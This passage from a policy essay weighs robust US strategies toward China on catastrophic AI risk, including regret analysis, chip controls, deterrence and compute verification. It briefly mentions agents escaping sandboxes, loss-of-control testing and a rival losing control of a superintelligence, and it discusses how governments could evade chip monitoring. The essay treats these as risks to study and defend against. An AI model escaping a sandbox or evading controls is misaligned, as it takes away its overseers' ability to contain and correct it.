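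As long as Americans believe step 3, they won't slow down, so nobody finds out whether China would have followed. Chinese developers can reason the same way, as Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek did in his blog post. An official in Beijing could repeat Thompson's four steps with the two countries swapped, and would have good evidence for the third, because the American president has publicly refused to slow down.

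## US policies that hold up whether or not China is serious

An American president has to choose a policy without knowing whether China's leaders are serious about catastrophic AI risk. The president can look for what analysts call robust policies, which turn out tolerably well in both cases but may not be the best choice in either.

### Choosing by regret

The table below uses invented numbers, on the same scale as the earlier game, to compare three policies. "Serious" means China would keep its side of a deal, and "verified small steps" are limited commitments that each country can check. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same circumstances.

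| Policy | Value if China is serious | Value if it is not | Regret if serious | Regret if not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Unverified deal | 10 | −10 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Verified small steps | 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If China is serious, the unverified deal is the best policy, and racing scores 8 points lower. If China isn't serious, racing is best, and the deal scores 12 points lower. Small steps score at most 3 points below the best policy in either case, so a president who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose them.

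This result depends on verification. If China isn't serious and cheats without getting caught, small steps might be worth −8 instead of 0. Their largest regret would then rise to 10, and racing would be the better choice because its largest regret is 8. The checks don't have to be perfect, though. Small steps still beat racing as long as cheating leaves their value above −6.

The method ignores how likely each answer is. A president who goes by average values would prefer small steps that work to racing only if he put the chance that China is serious above 29%, and would prefer the unverified deal only above 77%. The method also assumes that racing is fairly safe. If racing is worth −6, as in the earlier game's dangerous case, its largest regret is 16, and the method favors small steps even when the checks fail.

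### Security and safety rules at home

Protecting American models against theft is useful whether or not China is serious. Better security preserves the American lead if China isn't serious. If it is, security still keeps dangerous models away from criminals, and a promise to hold back a model does little good if somebody can steal it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a leader could lose much of its advantage through distillation, even if nobody steals the model.

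People who disagree about China's aims can agree that American AI laboratories should improve their security. In April 2026 Kyle Chan testified at a House hearing on Chinese theft of American AI. In his written statement, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. Members of Congress could support better security whether or not they accepted that claim.

Domestic safety rules that make companies test their models and report accidents are robust because, as Abiri argues, they protect Americans from terrorists and accidents whatever China does. Rules that slow development are less robust. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

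But some safety rules backfire in Gan's model if the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely overall. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower can catch up and also have very powerful systems. The model's numbers are illustrative, including the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. Still, the result gives Washington a reason to prefer rules that work early and to watch how far behind China is.

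### Talking and sharing safety methods

The United States loses little from the incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September if China isn't serious about AI risk, because the channel doesn't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them. If China is serious, the channel could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

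A hotline could also fail for practical reasons. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, so an urgent warning might reach officials who can't judge it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to start talking regularly before a crisis.

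The United States could go further and share safety methods with China. During the Cold War it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think countries should likewise share ways of controlling AI, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing them would help even if China cared only about winning.

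The difficulty is choosing what to share. A description of how an agent escaped from a sandbox helps the other country build a better sandbox and adds little to what its models can do. But a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably might also make them better products or weapons. Scientists could build on existing ties, since *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017.

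Critics of dialogue say it gives China time and information. Talks give China time only if America slows down while they continue, and so far it hasn't. The worry about information is more serious, since the leading country usually has more to reveal. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials answer that talks also give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations of AI theft. Negotiators can reduce the risk of giving away information by discussing how AI systems fail but not how companies train them.

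The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* argues that US-China AI talks should aim for "mutual visibility", in which each side sees what the other fears and how it is responding. It also argues for keeping tariffs and chips out of the talks, so that neither government can use a safety promise to bargain for something else.

### Small steps that invite a reply

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to reduce tension without first trusting each other. One country announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. If the other country responds, the first makes a slightly larger concession. If it doesn't, the first country stops, and has given up nothing essential to its defence.

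President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that America would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Each could detect the others' atmospheric tests from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections.

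The same method could work for AI if the first steps are easy to see. Washington could publish the results of loss-of-control tests on a leading American model and invite Beijing to do the same for a Chinese one. If Beijing did, each government could let the other's experts repeat a test, and later they might discuss which models were too dangerous to release openly. If Beijing ignored the first step, America would have lost very little. But an insincere China could match each easy step and stop at the first hard one, so its early replies would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

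### Chip export controls

Chip controls help most if China isn't serious. David Feith (2026), a former State Department official, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

However, Chinese companies can get around the controls. Asia Times describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a California server maker that sent at least $5.6 billion of technology to south-east Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. The investigation found that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

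People who favour cooperation object that the controls undermine it. The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A Chinese official who believes this may reject an American proposal that would make China safer. The controls didn't stop the talks in 2026, but they could still prevent a larger bargain, because China would be agreeing to restraint while America withheld the means to catch up.

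Gan's model provides an argument on the other side. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up with a leader that had paused in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On these assumptions, chip controls make a pause safer for America but less attractive to China.

The tools used to enforce the controls might later help enforce an agreement. In May 2025, as Fudan University notes, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills that would require controlled chips to have location verification. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes such checks as a trial for monitoring international agreements. Washington could use them against smuggling now and for inspections later, so the case for enforcement depends less on whether China is serious than the case for the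 controls themselves does.

### Deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rival states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

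Deterrence doesn't require China to be sincere, which is its main attraction. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that it works only if each government believes its rivals see advanced AI as dangerous or decisive enough to attack over. If China thought superintelligence was far off, it might not take the threat of attack seriously. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival to prevent what looks like harmless activity, though they think a visible intelligence explosion could change that.

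Deterrence also conflicts with some of the other policies. If laboratories become very hard to hack, covert sabotage stops working and missile strikes are the only option left. A mistaken belief about what is happening in one data centre could then start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence would probably only delay AI, because better algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. They don't rule out deterrence as an emergency measure.

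| Policy | If China is serious | If China is not serious | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing models | Keeps them from criminals and supports agreements | Protects the American lead | Makes covert sabotage harder, so deterrence relies more on missiles |
| Domestic testing rules | Reduce accidents and misuse | Reduce accidents and misuse | Some rules also slow America at the wrong time |
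| Incident channel | Prevents dangerous misunderstandings | Little lost | Nobody has defined an incident |
| Sharing safety methods | Both countries become safer | Lowers the risk of a Chinese accident | Some methods also improve capability |
| Reciprocal small steps | Can build towards larger agreements | Little lost early on | China could match only the easy steps |
| Chip controls | Give America more time, but add to mistrust | Slow a rival | Smuggling, and a motive for China to make its own chips |
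| Deterrence | Could frighten a careful rival into hiding its work | Might stop a reckless project | Could start a war |

The first five policies seem to hold up whether or not China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, provided that domestic rules mostly require testing and the first reciprocal steps stay small. The case for chip controls depends more on whether China is serious, and deterrence is risky either way.

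### What inspectors could check

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into three tasks. Inspectors would have to make sure known chips were not used for anything forbidden, track new chips as factories made them, and find any chips a government had hidden.

**Known chips.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. America and China would lead the agreement, which would gather AI chips into monitored sites. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two of the other proposals set the ban a thousand times higher. The treaty would still let companies run existing services such as ChatGPT. To prevent secret training, inspectors might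 limit how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need faster connections than running a finished model does.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check what thousands of chips are doing:

- Security features inside a chip could record its work.
- Network taps could copy the data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure electricity use and compare it with what the operator declared.
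- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could spy.

The three methods that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. An engineer in China who reported a secret project would take an enormous risk. Baker and colleagues think a government could probably evade the three technical methods until researchers make much more progress on them.

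Another problem is that neither country would trust a device the other had made. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that a data centre's operator commit to a record of its work before learning which parts inspectors will check. Inspectors would then test random samples, and several different computers would repeat the calculations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data entering or leaving a group of chips without needing a processor that both countries trust.

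**New chips** are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the required lithography machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become impossible before the other verification tasks do. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022, needs about 10 megawatts of power, and its cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. The cooling at a 1,000-chip site looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. If a government hid its chips, inspectors couldn't rule out a secret site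 of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) favours tracking chips over searching for data centres, for similar reasons.

The task also gets harder as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model would need fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how to check limits on the research itself and lists 28 mechanisms, including ways to find covert projects. Monitoring research is harder than counting chips and much more intrusive.

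Even perfect chip monitoring wouldn't show whether a model was safe. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable test can predict harmful behaviour by an AI.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It is much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, so the military understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would be among the hardest promises to check.

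Verification would also have to stay ahead of growing computing power. In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to maintain because a cheater with more chips can reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to respond. With his illustrative numbers, both countries have reason to keep a pause for 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this rises to 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the pause fails from the start.

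In the regret table, a limit on training would therefore be closer to the failed case today, because China could gain a great deal by cheating and inspectors might miss it. An incident channel or an exchange of test results would be closer to the successful case, because neither country would gain much by cheating. Whatever China does, America could also improve its later choices by paying for verification research now. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* notes that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support this kind of research.

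### Requests that would test China

Washington can also learn how serious China is by asking it to take steps that an insincere government would be unlikely to take. Such a request is useful if the US accepts the same terms, the steps reveal little that would help spies, and the request is not tied to chip sales. Otherwise, even a sincere government could have good reasons to refuse.

| Request to Beijing | What acceptance would show | Why a serious China might still refuse |
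|---|---|---|
| Agree what counts as an incident and name an office to handle it | Little, though refusal would be a bad sign | Ministries may disagree about who is in charge |
| Make leading developers publish tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers | Willingness to put burdens on its own companies | Results could embarrass companies or reveal dangerous abilities |
| Try out monitoring devices together at one small data centre in each country | Interest in agreements that both can check | Fear of espionage |
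| Declare its large data centres and the chips in them | Willingness to accept real scrutiny | America could use the list to enforce chip controls or plan sabotage |
| Stop the open release of models that could help make a pathogen | Willingness to give up influence and sales | It may think American closed models would gain from the rule |

The request for published tests may be the best place to start. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times. Beijing already requires some tests and could also require developers to publish safety results. Companies could publish summaries that leave out dangerous details, which would make it harder to use secrecy as an excuse for not publishing.

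Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes in which experts try to defeat the monitoring equipment. The US and China could run such a trial together using harmless computing work, so neither would have to expose a valuable model. An insincere government might join to learn how to cheat, but both countries would also learn which devices failed.

If China accepted the last two requests, that would be stronger evidence that it is serious, but a refusal would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because China could have other reasons to refuse. The US would also have to do whatever it asked of China, and it hasn't yet made safety testing compulsory at home.
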